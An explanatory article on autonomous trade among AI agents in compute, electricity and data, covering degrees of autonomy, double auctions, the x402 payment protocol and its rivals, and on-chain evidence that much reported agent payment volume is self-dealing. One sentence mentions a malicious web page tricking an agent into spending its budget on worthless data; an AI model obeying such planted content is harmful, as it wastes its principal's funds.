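# Trade in compute, energy and data among AI agents without human participation

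## What it means for software to trade on its own

In machine-to-machine trade, software decides for both the buyer and the seller, and no person approves the individual deal. The software may be a simple pricing program or an AI agent, which is a program that uses an AI model to take actions over many steps, such as placing orders or making payments. AI agents need computing time, electricity and data to run. Parts of this trade already exist. Algorithms place orders on electricity exchanges, and programs pay small sums for web requests. A market in which AI agents earn money, keep it and spend it on their own processors and power is still a proposal.

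### Agents, principals and owners

The word "agent" has two older meanings. In law, an agent acts for somebody else, the principal, while in economics an agent is anyone who makes choices under a budget. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, starts from the legal sense, in which AI agents act on behalf of human principals. It defines a principal as any stakeholder that deploys an agent, so a shopper who sends out an assistant and the shop whose program answers it are both principals. In what follows, the principal is the person or organisation for whom an agent acts and who owns the result. An economic agent is a party that chooses what to buy and sell under a budget and bears the gain or loss, for itself or for someone else.

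People usually own what they choose to buy, but a program can pick the seller and agree the price while a company pays the bill. The United Nations' System of National Accounts, the rulebook behind GDP figures, reserves the term "institutional unit" for an entity that can own assets, take on liabilities and transact in its own right. A company meets this definition, but a program spending the company's money does not.

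Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, use "economic agent" more loosely and treat AI systems as possible economic agents. Engineers build these systems to pursue an objective with the actions and information available, which is also how economists model a decision-maker. But after training, nobody is certain which objective a given system is pursuing.

### Three degrees of human absence

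The staff of a small firm that forecasts river floods might decide to buy 200 GPU-hours this week from one exchange, at $3 or less each. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor, the usual unit in which AI computing time is sold. A program then watches the price and sends the orders. In this first degree of autonomy, people own everything and set the strategy, budget and rules, but software places each trade without a person approving it. High-frequency share trading works this way. If the seller runs a similar program, the trade is already machine-to-machine.

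At the second degree, software also chooses goals, counterparties and spending within a budget. The firm gives an AI agent $1,000 and asks for a better forecast by Friday. The agent might conclude that river-gauge readings would help more than extra computing, find a seller, negotiate a price and pay. Hadfield and Koh cite a more ambitious example from the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, in which an agent gets $100,000 and a few months to turn it into $1 million on a retail web platform. The principal still owns the money and sets the spending limit. How often a person must approve the agent's actions is adjustable. In the scheme that *AESP* (2026) proposes, the principal writes a policy that either permits an action or refers it to a human. Shahidi and colleagues treat knowing when to defer as a separate design problem from knowing how to act.

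The third degree begins when software keeps its earnings and pays its own costs. The forecasting agent would sell its forecasts, keep the revenue in its own account and use it to rent processors, and no owner would collect the surplus. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) outlines such an arrangement. Owners of graphics processors would list their capacity on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. Agents would bid for it from their own digital wallets, negotiate power rates with electricity producers, and pay both bills with cryptocurrency earned from services. People would still make the rules and presumably operate the hardware. Xu acknowledges that today's agents cannot own assets, make binding agreements or receive payment directly, and that a human holds the legal identity, the bank account or the keys for each one.

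The first two degrees differ in how much the principal leaves the program to decide; the program's sophistication matters little. A neural network that prices a battery's output very well is still at the first degree if its owner has fixed the battery, the market and the limits. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, draws a similar boundary by excluding trading bots that follow fixed rules from its definition of an autonomous financial agent. It also excludes tools that need a human to confirm each transaction, which fall below the first degree here.

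From here on, "first", "second" and "third degree" refer to this scale. The scale is needed because most discussion of a "machine economy" does not distinguish between the three. Hartwich, Rieger and colleagues (2023) apply the term to economies in which non-human agents exchange information and value autonomously, but in some of their four types, people take part in the deals and the governance. Promoters of cryptocurrency wallets for AI agents go further and claim that a wallet lets an agent earn, spend and "survive" on its own.

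*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) disputes that last claim. In AI research, autonomy means acting on one's own perception and learning instead of on fixed rules. In blockchain circles, it means resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. The paper argues that a wallet provides neither, because it makes the agent no more intelligent and the operator can still switch off the server. A wallet does provide automation, meaning payment without human approval, but ordinary financial systems can provide that too. The paper does concede to promoters that a blockchain payment system can be neutral, in that it treats an agent's transaction the same as a person's.

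On the scale above, a wallet lets an agent trade without a person's approval, but the agent still has an owner. An agent that nobody could shut down would not own anything for that reason alone, and legal title to its earnings would not protect an agent from losing its server.

Industry scales tend to measure something else. Payments Dive reported in February 2026 on the annual letter of Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, who thought agentic commerce (shopping through AI agents) had been "overhyped too early in some corners". They set out five levels, from the rudimentary tools of the day to a distant fifth stage, based on how much of the shopping a customer hands over. The customer still pays and receives the goods, so even the fifth level falls short of the third degree.

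### How a double auction sets a price

Traders with any degree of autonomy need a rule that turns offers into deals. A common rule for standardised goods is the double auction, which stock exchanges use. Buyers and sellers both submit prices, and the auction matches them.

Suppose three buyers each want one megawatt-hour (MWh, or 1,000 kilowatt-hours) of electricity and bid $20, $17 and $12. Three sellers each have one to sell and ask $10, $14 and $18. The rule pairs the highest bid with the lowest ask, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. The $20 bid is above the $10 ask, and the $17 bid is above the $14 ask, so those two pairs trade. The $12 bid is below the $18 ask, so the third pair does not.

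Any single price between $14 and $17 would work. At $13 there would be two buyers but only one seller, and at $17.50 there would be two sellers but only one buyer. A common convention is to set the clearing price halfway between the marginal bid and ask, the last pair that can still trade, which gives (17 + 14) / 2 = $15.50. Both buyers pay this price and both sellers receive it. Together, the four gain $13 relative to their bids and asks, and no other matching would have produced more.

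The rule can reward dishonest bids. If the $17 buyer pretends that the unit is worth only $15, the trade still goes through and the price drops to $14.50. If the same buyer pretends it is worth $13, the trade is lost. Traders therefore benefit from guessing what others will do, and a trading program may guess well or badly. One fix is to cancel the marginal trade, charge the remaining buyer $17 and pay the remaining seller $14. Nobody then gains by misstating a value, but a trade worth $3 is lost and the auctioneer keeps another $3. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when traders know only their own values and are free to walk away, no rule can in general complete every worthwhile trade, reward honest bids and avoid a subsidy.

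### From markets inside a computer to an economy of agents

The idea of letting software trade is older than today's AI agents. In 1988 Mark Miller, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Eric Drexler of MIT's AI laboratory published a pair of papers on markets inside computer systems. The first, *Markets and Computation*, proposed "agoric systems", named after the Greek *agora*, a meeting and market place. In these systems, the owners of storage space and processor time charge "objects", meaning programs or parts of programs, for using them. Each object passes its costs on to whatever it serves, perhaps with a royalty added, until the bill reaches the person at the end of the chain. An idle personal computer could earn money for its owner by serving others.

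Their main argument was that an operating system that allocates a machine by fixed rules cannot determine which of thousands of programs has the most urgent need, whereas a price reflects that information from the programs themselves. They also argued that the common "round-robin" scheduler is unfair. It gives every process an equal turn, so a program can get more of the machine by spawning copies of itself. Charging for turns removes that incentive.

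To show that such simple objects could trade, Miller and Drexler pointed to laboratory double auctions in which people swapped abstract tokens. The people knew no economic theory and nothing about one another's preferences, yet prices moved quickly to the level that theory calls optimal. Spencer Star then ran double auctions among programs with simple decision procedures and got comparable efficiency. These results are decent evidence for trading at the first degree but little evidence for the second, because experimenters in such studies normally tell each trader what a token is worth, so the traders skip the harder task of deciding what to want.

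The companion paper, *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (1988), describes how to auction each slice of processor time. The double auction doesn't work here because a process has to be running in order to bid, and it is bidding for the processor it needs to run. The paper instead uses sealed bids, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. But a process whose bid was too low would never run, so it could never raise its bid. The paper solves this by making bids rise automatically. A bid that starts at 2 and rises by 0.5 a second overtakes a rival fixed at 5 after six seconds.

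Objects paid landlords rent for storage space, covered it by charging the objects that relied on them, and were evicted when they ran out of money. This removed useless data, even when it was spread across machines owned by companies that did not trust each other. An object that had to cover its own rent resembled a small-scale version of the third degree only in part, because a person or company owned the machine and collected the rent, and the chain of payments began with a user willing to pay.

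Later work focused on the trader rather than the marketplace. In *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, Parkes and Wellman (2015) described AI research as an attempt to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational decision-maker of textbook economics, and reviewed its progress. By 2025, AI agents could use websites and carry out long tasks, and researchers began asking what happens when very many of them trade at once.

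*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) defines a "sandbox economy" as a set of linked digital markets where AI agents transact with one another. It classifies these economies by origin and permeability. The origin is intentional if the market was built for a purpose, or emergent if it arose as a by-product of many people adopting agents. Permeability is how much the market and the human economy affect each other.

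| | Permeable to the human economy | Sealed off from it |
|---|---|---|
| **Emergent** | AI agents simply join existing markets as they spread | A separate market forms because people and AI agents find it hard to transact with each other |
| **Intentional** | Designers build an agent market with its own currency, convertible into ordinary money under human oversight | Researchers build a closed market for safe experiments |

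Tomašev and colleagues think that, by default, an economy of AI agents will emerge without planning and be closely connected to the human economy. They would prefer deliberate design and offer several proposals for steering agent markets, but they see two limits on how far anyone can separate the two economies. A completely sealed agent economy would be useless, since its value lies in what it delivers to people outside. The degree of separation also depends on everybody's combined choices, so no single company or government can set it.

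Their warning case is the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Both cite a 2017 study by Andrei Kirilenko and co-authors, but Tomašev and colleagues write that trading algorithms triggered the crash, while Hadfield and Koh write only that automated trading probably made it worse, which is the safer claim. Hadfield and Koh put the temporary loss at about $1 trillion. Either way, the programs involved were far simpler than today's AI agents and people owned all of them, so a market can move too fast for its supervisors even at the first degree.

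Agent markets in computing time and electricity can hardly be sealed off from the human economy, though data is easier to isolate. The megawatt-hour that an agent buys could have heated a house, and a price spike in trade among agents also affects households on the same grid.

### What any such market needs

Software can trade on its own only if there is a way to pay, a good that the seller can deliver, a trader that can choose, and an owner who is accountable for the deal.

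In 1988, Miller and Drexler knew of no secure way for two mutually untrusted machines to exchange money without a trusted third machine acting as a bank. Small payments are also difficult because the fees can exceed the payment itself. Xu gives the example of a $0.001 query to an AI model, compared with card-style fees of $0.30 plus a percentage. Newer payment protocols are designed for payments this small.

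Delivery works differently for different goods. The double auction above assumes identical units, which is reasonable for electricity at one place and hour. It is less reasonable for compute, because an hour on an old graphics processor is a poor substitute for an hour on a new one. Data is more unusual still, because the seller keeps all of it after the sale.

An agent's ability to choose also depends on what is on sale. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of a house sale, where the seller mostly cares about price and speed, while the buyer weighs dozens of things, from commuting time to the neighbourhood. An agent acting for the buyer therefore has many more chances to misjudge what its principal wants. By that reasoning, electricity should be among the easiest things to leave to software and data among the hardest.

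Hadfield and Koh see two ways the law could assign responsibility for an agent's actions. It could require every agent that enters a contract to have a registered person or company behind it, accountable for whatever it does. But courts seldom hold people liable for conduct they could neither foresee nor control, and someone who gives an agent an instruction as broad as "make $1 million" can't foresee much of what it will do. Alternatively, the law could make the agent a legal person, as it did with the corporation. The agent would then need assets in its own name that a court could seize.

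## How one program pays another for data and services

x402 is an open protocol that lets a program pay for a web request as part of the request. It is the most widely used way to avoid the usual steps of online shopping, which are opening an account, entering a card number and confirming the order. Those steps are far too much work for a program buying a single river-gauge reading from a seller it has never dealt with. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", one of the numbered replies a web server can send, like "404 Not Found".

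Visa dates the 402 status code to 1997, when the web's engineers reserved it for a future in which paying for content would be routine. Card fees hindered such payments, and the web came to rely on advertising instead. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and Cloudflare, whose network relays traffic between websites and their visitors, revived the code for x402, a protocol they launched in May 2025. The Linux Foundation now oversees it.

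### An x402 purchase, step by step

Suppose the flood-forecasting agent wants a reading that costs $0.001. PayAI's *x402 Reference*, the documentation of a company that processes such payments, gives the full sequence:

1. The agent's software asks the seller's server for the reading, as a browser would ask for a page.
2. The server finds no payment attached and replies with code 402. The reply lists the amount, the token, the blockchain, the seller's address and a time limit. The token is usually USDC, a stablecoin, which is a digital token meant to keep the value of a currency (here the US dollar). Amounts are in millionths of a dollar, so this price appears as 1000.
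3. The agent's software signs an authorisation with the private key of its wallet. The authorisation names the payer, the recipient and the exact amount, and includes a random number so that nobody can use it twice. It also expires, after 65 seconds in PayAI's example. The software then repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
4. The server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that deals with the blockchain for the seller. The facilitator checks that the signature is genuine, the wallet holds enough, the amount covers the price, the authorisation is still in date, the details match what the seller asked for, and a trial run of the transfer succeeds.
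5. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the network fee, known as gas. The money moves straight from the buyer's wallet to the seller's.
6. The server returns the reading, along with a receipt that identifies the transaction on the blockchain.

The facilitator can refuse a payment but can't change its recipient or amount, because the signature fixes both. Sellers who don't want to rely on an outside facilitator can run their own.

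Once a person or company has put money in the wallet and let the software use the wallet's key, the software pays automatically, without anyone approving the payment. Cloudflare's developer documentation describes buyer software with an optional step for human confirmation, but x402 does not require that step. It does not require an AI agent either. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, notes that any script can run the same sequence and leave the same record. The protocol therefore works the same way at the first and second degrees of autonomy and, in principle, at the third.

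### Why a card cannot carry a $0.001 purchase

The table compares card fees with the average network fee, or gas, for x402 payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain. Card fees vary, so the table assumes 30 cents plus 2.9% of the price. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts the gas for 136.7 million payments at about $355,583, or roughly a quarter of a cent each.

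| Price | Assumed card fee | Average network fee on Base |
|---|---|---|
| $0.001 | $0.300 (300 times the price) | $0.0026 (2.6 times the price) |
| $0.01 | $0.300 (30 times the price) | $0.0026 (26%) |
| $1 | $0.329 (33%) | $0.0026 (0.26%) |
| $10 | $0.590 (5.9%) | $0.0026 (0.03%) |

A seller who accepted card payments for a $0.001 reading would lose almost 30 cents on every sale and would need to charge about 31 cents to break even.

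x402 looks worse in the last column than its promoters suggest. At $0.001, the network fee is also larger than the purchase, and the sale works only because the facilitator covers the fee. Either someone must keep paying that subsidy or sellers must bundle many small payments into one.

Buyers can also bundle small purchases into one card payment, for example by prepaying $10 for 10,000 readings, at a fee of 59 cents. Companies have long sold access to their APIs (the interfaces through which one program requests data or work from another) to registered customers and billed them by usage. But an agent that wants one reading from each of 500 sellers it has never dealt with would have to open 500 accounts and prepay $5,000 to get 50 cents' worth of data. An x402 buyer needs no account, because the seller grants access on payment.

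### Rival schemes and where a person approves the spending

The protocol most similar to x402 is the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo launched in March 2026. It also builds on the 402 reply, and MPP software can buy from existing x402 sellers without modification. According to Cloudflare, MPP adds payment by card and by Bitcoin's Lightning network, as well as "sessions", in which a buyer runs up many small charges as it uses a service. Sessions address the fee problem above because the parties don't have to settle each fraction of a cent separately. As with x402, a person decides at the start to fund the wallet or supply the card.

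With Mastercard Agent Pay for Machines, a person authorizes spending before an AI agent makes payments. Mastercard's example is a coffee shop that wants a website. The agent finds suppliers of photographs, text, a domain name and hosting, and presents a plan with an estimated budget. The owner approves the plan and sets a spending limit, which a program on a blockchain records. The agent then pays with vouchers that sellers can verify without using the blockchain. Sellers submit their vouchers in batches, so 10,000 payments of $0.001 could become one settlement of $10, which Mastercard guarantees.

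Mastercard launched the service in June with more than 30 partners, including Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe and Tempo (Mastercard, 2026), so "rival" describes it only loosely. In October, *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) described a Mastercard demonstration in which a granola bar maker gives her agent $400 to create and run an advertising campaign, including buying images, music and a script. Roberts reports that the tool runs on x402. Demand is less certain. In late November, EconoTimes' *Mastercard Executive Outlines Two Payment Flows for Agentic Commerce* reported that Christian Rau, who leads Mastercard's blockchain work, thinks repeated micropayments between agents could serve uses that have not yet emerged.

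The other two schemes concern shopping more than trade between machines. OpenAI and Stripe's ACP (Agentic Commerce Protocol) connects an AI assistant to shops so that the user can complete a purchase inside the conversation. Because the user approves each order, this is not machine-to-machine trade in the sense used here. Google's AP2 (Agent Payments Protocol) lets a seller verify that a user authorised an agent's purchase. The user signs a digital "mandate", either for a particular basket of goods or, in advance, for any purchase that meets stated conditions. An advance mandate lets the agent buy when the user is not present.

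| Scheme | Where a person authorises the spending | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| x402 | Funds the wallet; need not approve single payments | In use since May 2025 |
| MPP | Funds the wallet or supplies the card | In use since March 2026; on the path to becoming a formal internet standard |
| Agent Pay for Machines | Approves a plan and a spending limit | Launched June 2026; Mastercard and partners still testing uses |
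| ACP | Completes each purchase in the chat | An emerging standard for shopping |
| AP2 | Signs a mandate for one basket or for future purchases | An emerging standard for proving authorisation |

The ranking may shift quickly. Jorn Lambert, Mastercard's head of product, told Roberts that a year earlier he and others in the industry had expected "ACP" to be central to agent commerce. He said mass-market personal agents had already made that view outdated. Roberts explains ACP as a protocol for communication between agents, which only loosely fits the OpenAI and Stripe checkout standard, so the remark is weak evidence about that standard's prospects. The schemes are also converging. Visa, which contributed to MPP, notes that several card-based protocols are adding stablecoins, while MPP already settles in ordinary money as well as stablecoins.

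### Cloudflare's gateway

Data suits these payments better than compute or energy does, because it can arrive in the same web reply as the receipt and a single item can be worth a fraction of a cent. An hour of computing takes an hour to deliver, and electricity reaches buyers only through a grid with registered customers. In *Mastercard launches protocol to let AI agents pay each other, send micropayments*, Weiss (2026) gives the example of an agent seeking a website's data piece by piece.

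Most websites have no software for charging visitors per request. Cloudflare's Monetization Gateway is meant to provide it. Cloudflare already relays its customers' traffic, so it can stop a request, quote a price over x402 and check the payment before letting the request through. The seller writes the rules, and *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, Ridgely and Papper) gives examples such as one cent for every request to a particular part of a site, or up to $2 for generating an image, depending on the computing it takes. A site could also let account holders in as usual and charge only visitors without accounts. Sellers receive stablecoins, which they can spend or exchange for money in a bank account.

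Cloudflare opened a waiting list for the gateway in July 2026. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and AWS Embed x402 Agent Payments at the Edge* (2026) reported that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had released the same capability for general use two weeks earlier. Cloudflare's version, which settles payments in USDC on Base, entered a closed beta on 30 September for eligible buyers and sellers in the United States. A Cloudflare product manager told Grigera Naón (*Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents*, 2026) that the company planned to make the gateway widely available by early 2027. Early sellers, according to Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026), include Ceramic.ai, the investors' social network Stocktwits and Cloudflare's own AI Gateway, which gives customers access to AI models. They charge agents for API access, software tools and tokens, the small pieces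 of text by which AI companies meter model use.

The seller's staff still set the prices, and the buyer's owner still funds the wallet. Cloudflare has announced agent wallets with spending controls, but according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026), the controls limit single payments, not sequences of them. With a cap of $1 per payment, an agent could still make 500 payments of 90 cents unless the wallet ran out of money.

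### Why data is hard to price

A payment system lets one program charge another for data, but it doesn't determine the price. Suppose a network of river gauges costs $50,000 a year to run and answers a million requests. At five cents a request the network covers its costs, but it turns away a forecaster to whom a reading is worth one cent, even though answering one more request costs almost nothing. At one cent it needs five million requests to break even. A double auction doesn't solve this problem, because it rations a limited number of units and the network can copy its readings without limit. If a second network publishes the same readings, each has a reason to undercut the other until the price approaches zero and neither can pay for its gauges.

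In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a buyer cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. An agent looking for gauge readings can inspect the seller's description, but until it sees a reading, it can't check whether the number is accurate or whether it already has the same number from another source.

Data is also easy to resell. An agent could buy a river-level reading for five cents and sell copies to 100 others at a cent each, making 95 cents while the gauge network loses as much as $5 in sales. The harm depends on how quickly the data goes stale. A reading from six hours ago is little use for forecasting tonight's flood, so resellers have only a short time to sell it. A 20-year archive of river levels keeps its value, so the first buyer can become a permanent competitor. Payment per request therefore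 suits live feeds much better than archives, which include much of the text and images that AI companies want for training.

Sellers have four partial answers. The simplest is a posted price per request, which x402's standard payment option supports. The buyer can only accept or reject the price, and each mistake loses very little money. The standard exchange has no step for a counter-offer, so it doesn't support the haggling Roberts imagines, in which agents negotiate whether a piece of data should cost 50 or 75 cents. The flood-warning service and the curious hobbyist pay the same amount. x402 also has an option called "upto" for prices that vary. Ling and colleagues found 259 listings that offered it, but 185 came from a single address that had never settled a payment.

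Free samples help with Arrow's problem. Agent Gateway's *Your Agent Pays. Our API Responds*, a sales page for a small bundle of data services, offers 50 free requests a day and then charges from $0.001. Samples work for a steady stream of data, where today's quality is a fair guide to tomorrow's, but not for a single fact, since the sample would be the whole product. Agent Gateway also counts free requests by IP address, so an agent with many addresses might never have to pay.

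A buyer could use reputation to judge whether a seller's past readings were accurate, but Hodge lists reputation that an agent can check for itself among the things agent commerce still lacks. A listing in Coinbase's catalogue of x402 sellers is a poor substitute. When Ling and colleagues tested the 910 web hosts listed there for Base, only 474 still replied with a request for payment. A long sales record is also weak evidence, because a seller can create one by buying from itself through other wallets, getting its money back each time while the facilitator pays the network fee.

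Licence terms could forbid resale or AI training, but x402's price message has no standard field for a licence, as it does for a description and a file format, although it allows extensions. Publishers can negotiate licences individually, but Cloudflare concedes that this is out of reach for those without scale and leverage, which is why it introduced charges for AI crawlers (programs that collect web pages for AI companies). A licence is also hard to enforce once the data has left the seller's server. Cloudflare's Pay Per Use scheme pays publishers according to how AI companies use their content, but the buyers themselves report that use, so publishers have to trust their figures (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*). A seller is also unlikely to sue over a $0.001 reading, even if it can find out who bought it.

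### Refunds, delivery and the owner of the wallet

An x402 receipt proves that money moved, but not that the buyer got what it paid for. One x402 software library on Hex, a code repository, gives the buyer some protection by checking the payment, preparing the answer, and settling just before sending it. If the seller's server reports an error, the buyer pays nothing. But the buyer still pays if the server returns a wrong river level with a success code, or if the connection drops just after settlement. The buyer's wallet could also run empty between the check and the settlement. With this library, the seller would then have prepared the answer without being paid, but would not yet have sent it.

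Card customers can ask their bank to reverse a payment, but a stablecoin transfer is final. Lohe and colleagues present "zero chargebacks" as an advantage, and it is one for sellers. A buyer gets a refund only if the seller chooses to send a new payment. The loss on one bad reading is trivial, but an agent that buys 100,000 of them has lost $100 and has no procedure for getting it back. Mastercard's guarantee covers settlement, so it mainly assures sellers that they will get paid.

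One remedy is to delay payment. Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* proposes a deferred payment scheme that would allow time for disputes and combine many charges into one payment. A delay helps only if somebody can decide who is right, and judging whether a reading was accurate costs far more than a tenth of a cent. An auditor could make this affordable by checking, for instance, one purchase in 10,000 and reversing a whole batch if the check fails, but neither x402 nor MPP provides one.

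The authorisation in an x402 purchase identifies a wallet but not its owner. One company may control thousands of wallets, and a wallet service may hold money for thousands of customers, so even tracing a wallet's funds may not reveal the person or company behind the purchase. Sellers can ask for more identification through other systems. Mastercard gives every agent in its scheme a credential, and Cloudflare's gateway will let sellers require verified identity, though doing so excludes the anonymous buyers x402 was meant to admit. Public registries of agents also exist, but registration is voluntary and most owners don't register their agents.

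Knowing the owner would still not settle who pays for a mistake. If a malicious web page tricks an agent into spending its budget on worthless data, Visa says the person who gave the agent its task, the platform that ran it, the company that built the model, or the merchant might have to pay. Until a court or a contract settles the question, the loss stays with whoever funded the wallet.

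## How much agents buy and sell today

Anyone can count x402 payments on public blockchains. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the blockchain-analysis firm Chainalysis counted about 1,500 payments on Base by mid-2025 and more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. More than 87% of them were for less than 10 cents. *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (FintecDaily, 2026), a Chinese account of the same research, puts the total across Base, Solana and other blockchains at over 165 million payments worth more than $50 million, an average of about 30 cents.

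These figures measure how often software used one payment protocol, x402. To estimate trade by AI agents from them, an analyst has to determine which transfers are x402 payments, whether the buyer and seller are different parties, and whether the buyer is an agent. Published estimates differ widely mainly because analysts handle these problems differently or skip some of them.

### Which transfers count

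The Base blockchain does not show which transactions used x402, because it does not record the web requests behind them. Ling and colleagues therefore count a USDC transfer if it uses the type of signed authorisation x402 uses and was submitted by one of 30 known facilitators. This rule gives 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million for the 280 days from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. Without the facilitator condition, the value rises to $772 million, because other services use the same type of authorisation. Counting every USDC transfer from any address that has ever submitted such an authorisation gives $42.3 billion.

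Even careful counts disagree. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, found another 11.6 million payments on Base in 30 days, from data they collected in early August. Adding these to the count by Ling and colleagues gives about 148 million. Yet Chainalysis had counted only 138.5 million by the end of September, according to *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026). Chainalysis presumably uses a narrower rule for which payments to count.

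Estimates in dollars differ more widely. Levine compares three figures for the same 30 days in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*. Bloomberg reported $24 million, citing x402's own website. The data company Allium found about $3 million on the blockchain. Lucas Shin of Artemis Analytics then removed wallets that repeatedly paid themselves or passed money in circles, which left $1.6 million. Levine works for a16z crypto, which invests in this industry, and so has little reason to prefer the smallest number.

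The number of transfers can also rise when very little money changes hands. x402 transfers reached 8.7 million in the week of 17 August 2026, the highest weekly count of the year, but Cryptopolitan (2026) put their combined value at $367,950, or about four cents each.

### Money that stays with its owner

Investigators detect fake trading on exchanges by looking for wallets that trade around the clock, repeat identical amounts or share a source of funds. AI agents making real purchases also do all of these things, because they run day and night, pay fixed prices and often get their money from one company account. Ling and colleagues therefore mainly test whether the money reaches anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets.

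They traced who had funded the wallets that paid the busiest recipients, and where those recipients then sent the money. If one source funded many wallets that paid almost nobody except a single recipient, they treated the source, the wallets and the recipient as one cluster. They left out exchanges and other addresses that fund unrelated customers. They then sorted each payment into one of three categories.

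| Category | Test | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or no money ever leaves the cluster | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal | Payer and recipient belong to one cluster, but some money leaves it | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside any cluster the payer belongs to | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025 and then stopped within two seconds of each other. The largest internal cluster belongs to an operator called lnpay. The cluster's funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and they made 31.6 million payments to one recipient. That recipient took in $415,765 and sent 98% of it back to the funder. These payments count as internal rather than fictitious only because the recipient didn't send back the other 2%.

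Some internal payments could reflect real sales. For example, a company that hosts wallets for its customers might fund them all from one account and use the transfers to record sales. Ling and colleagues answer that nobody counts entries in a payment processor's internal ledger as sales by merchants. That is a good reason to distrust the count, but some of the payments could still come from real customers. The classification looks fairly robust. If clusters are counted as genuine when the only evidence against them is a shared funder, fictitious and internal payments still make up 72% of the total, down from 85%.

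Ling and colleagues use these categories to estimate upper and lower bounds on independent trade. The upper bound is $20.3 million, the value of all internal and unattributed payments. The lower bound is $187,861, the unattributed money that reached a seller in Coinbase's public catalogue. This lower bound could be too high, because a catalogue seller may have bought from itself through a wallet that the researchers failed to connect to it. It could also be too low, because it excludes real services outside the catalogue.

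### Why a large count costs so little

Someone who controls two wallets can send the same dollar back and forth repeatedly without losing it, so reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost about $356,000 in network fees, which facilitators usually cover. Ling and colleagues give a range of $96,000 to $554,000 for these fees. They estimate that the lnpay cluster cost its funder about $6,900, the amount the funder did not get back.

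High payment counts can also benefit services and crypto tokens, because public rankings list x402 services by number of payments and some tokens' promoters cite high volumes. Daily payments began their largest sustained fall when Coinbase, the largest facilitator, introduced a charge per payment on 1 January 2026. Several fleets of wallets were shutting down in the same month, so the charge may explain only part of the fall.

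The number of payers isn't evidence of a growing market either. In October 2025, 175,234 wallets made x402 payments. Many of them were paying to create PING, a joke cryptocurrency that people could obtain only through x402. By January the number of wallets had fallen to 14,581, while payments per wallet had risen from 23 to 832.

Chainalysis offers other signs of growing use. The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes, and about 90% of qualifying wallets received another deposit within 30 days. Grigera Naón takes the repeat deposits to mean that developers are funding continuing work. That may be true, but wallets that circulate money also spend quickly and stay active for a long time. Ling and colleagues describe one internal cluster in which money came back 16 seconds after the operator funded a payer. Wallets in the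 fictitious category stayed active for a median of 220 days.

### Many listings, few sales

Counting listings also overstates supply. In June 2026, Coinbase's catalogue held 25,163 listings that accepted payment on Base, but these had only 811 distinct payment recipients. Of these recipients, 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10. Median lifetime revenue among the 624 was $3.96. Two recipients accounted for 77% of all listings and had earned about $2,234 between them. Their listings were apparently generated from templates.

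Jin and colleagues count 84,314 sellers and 16,892 buyers in the 30 days they studied. They count every address that received an x402 payment as a seller, and one owner can create thousands of addresses, so the base of sellers may be less broad than they describe. The payments totaled $639,049, or less than $8 per seller address.

If AI agents traded with one another, many sellers would also buy, and money would pass along chains from one agent to the next. Ling and colleagues found almost none of this. Money flowed from groups of payers to central recipients, and very few pairs of wallets paid each other in both directions. Ordinary shops and their customers would produce the same pattern, so it doesn't suggest that the payments are fake. It does mean there is little evidence of the third degree of autonomy, in which an agent would cover its expenses with what it earned from others. The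 repeat deposits fit a simpler arrangement in which a person or company keeps refilling the wallet.

### Telling an agent from a script

Blockchain records do not show how many purchases software decided on for itself. Suppose an employee of the flood-forecasting firm writes a script that buys a river-gauge reading every hour, and the firm later replaces it with an AI agent that studies the weather and buys a reading when it decides it needs one. The script works at the first degree of autonomy and the agent at the second, but their purchases leave the same record on the blockchain.

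Hodge tried to estimate the amount of genuine trade for TRM Labs. Hodge started with $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025, then removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. That left $25.6 million. These screens are looser than the cluster test. A seller that controls 337 wallets can appear to have far more than ten buyers, so some of the remaining money may still be moving between wallets with the same owner. The screens also remove honest sellers with fewer than ten buyers.

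Hodge then applied two tests to the $25.6 million:

- The permissive test accepts a payer whose payments average less than $1 and vary in amount. It attributes 7.5% of the money to possible agents, or about $1.9 million.
- The strict test also requires the payer to have kept this up for months, and either to have joined a public registry of agents or to have paid more than one seller. It leaves 0.6%, or about $154,000.

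Hodge reasons that an agent tries different products, while a script calls one service at one price. He acknowledges that this criterion may miss many agents, because an agent with a single job could pay one seller the same price every time. The strict test also misses new agents, and those that use one seller and never registered. More important for trade in compute, both tests would exclude an agent that only rented processors at $3 an hour, because its average payment would be above $1.

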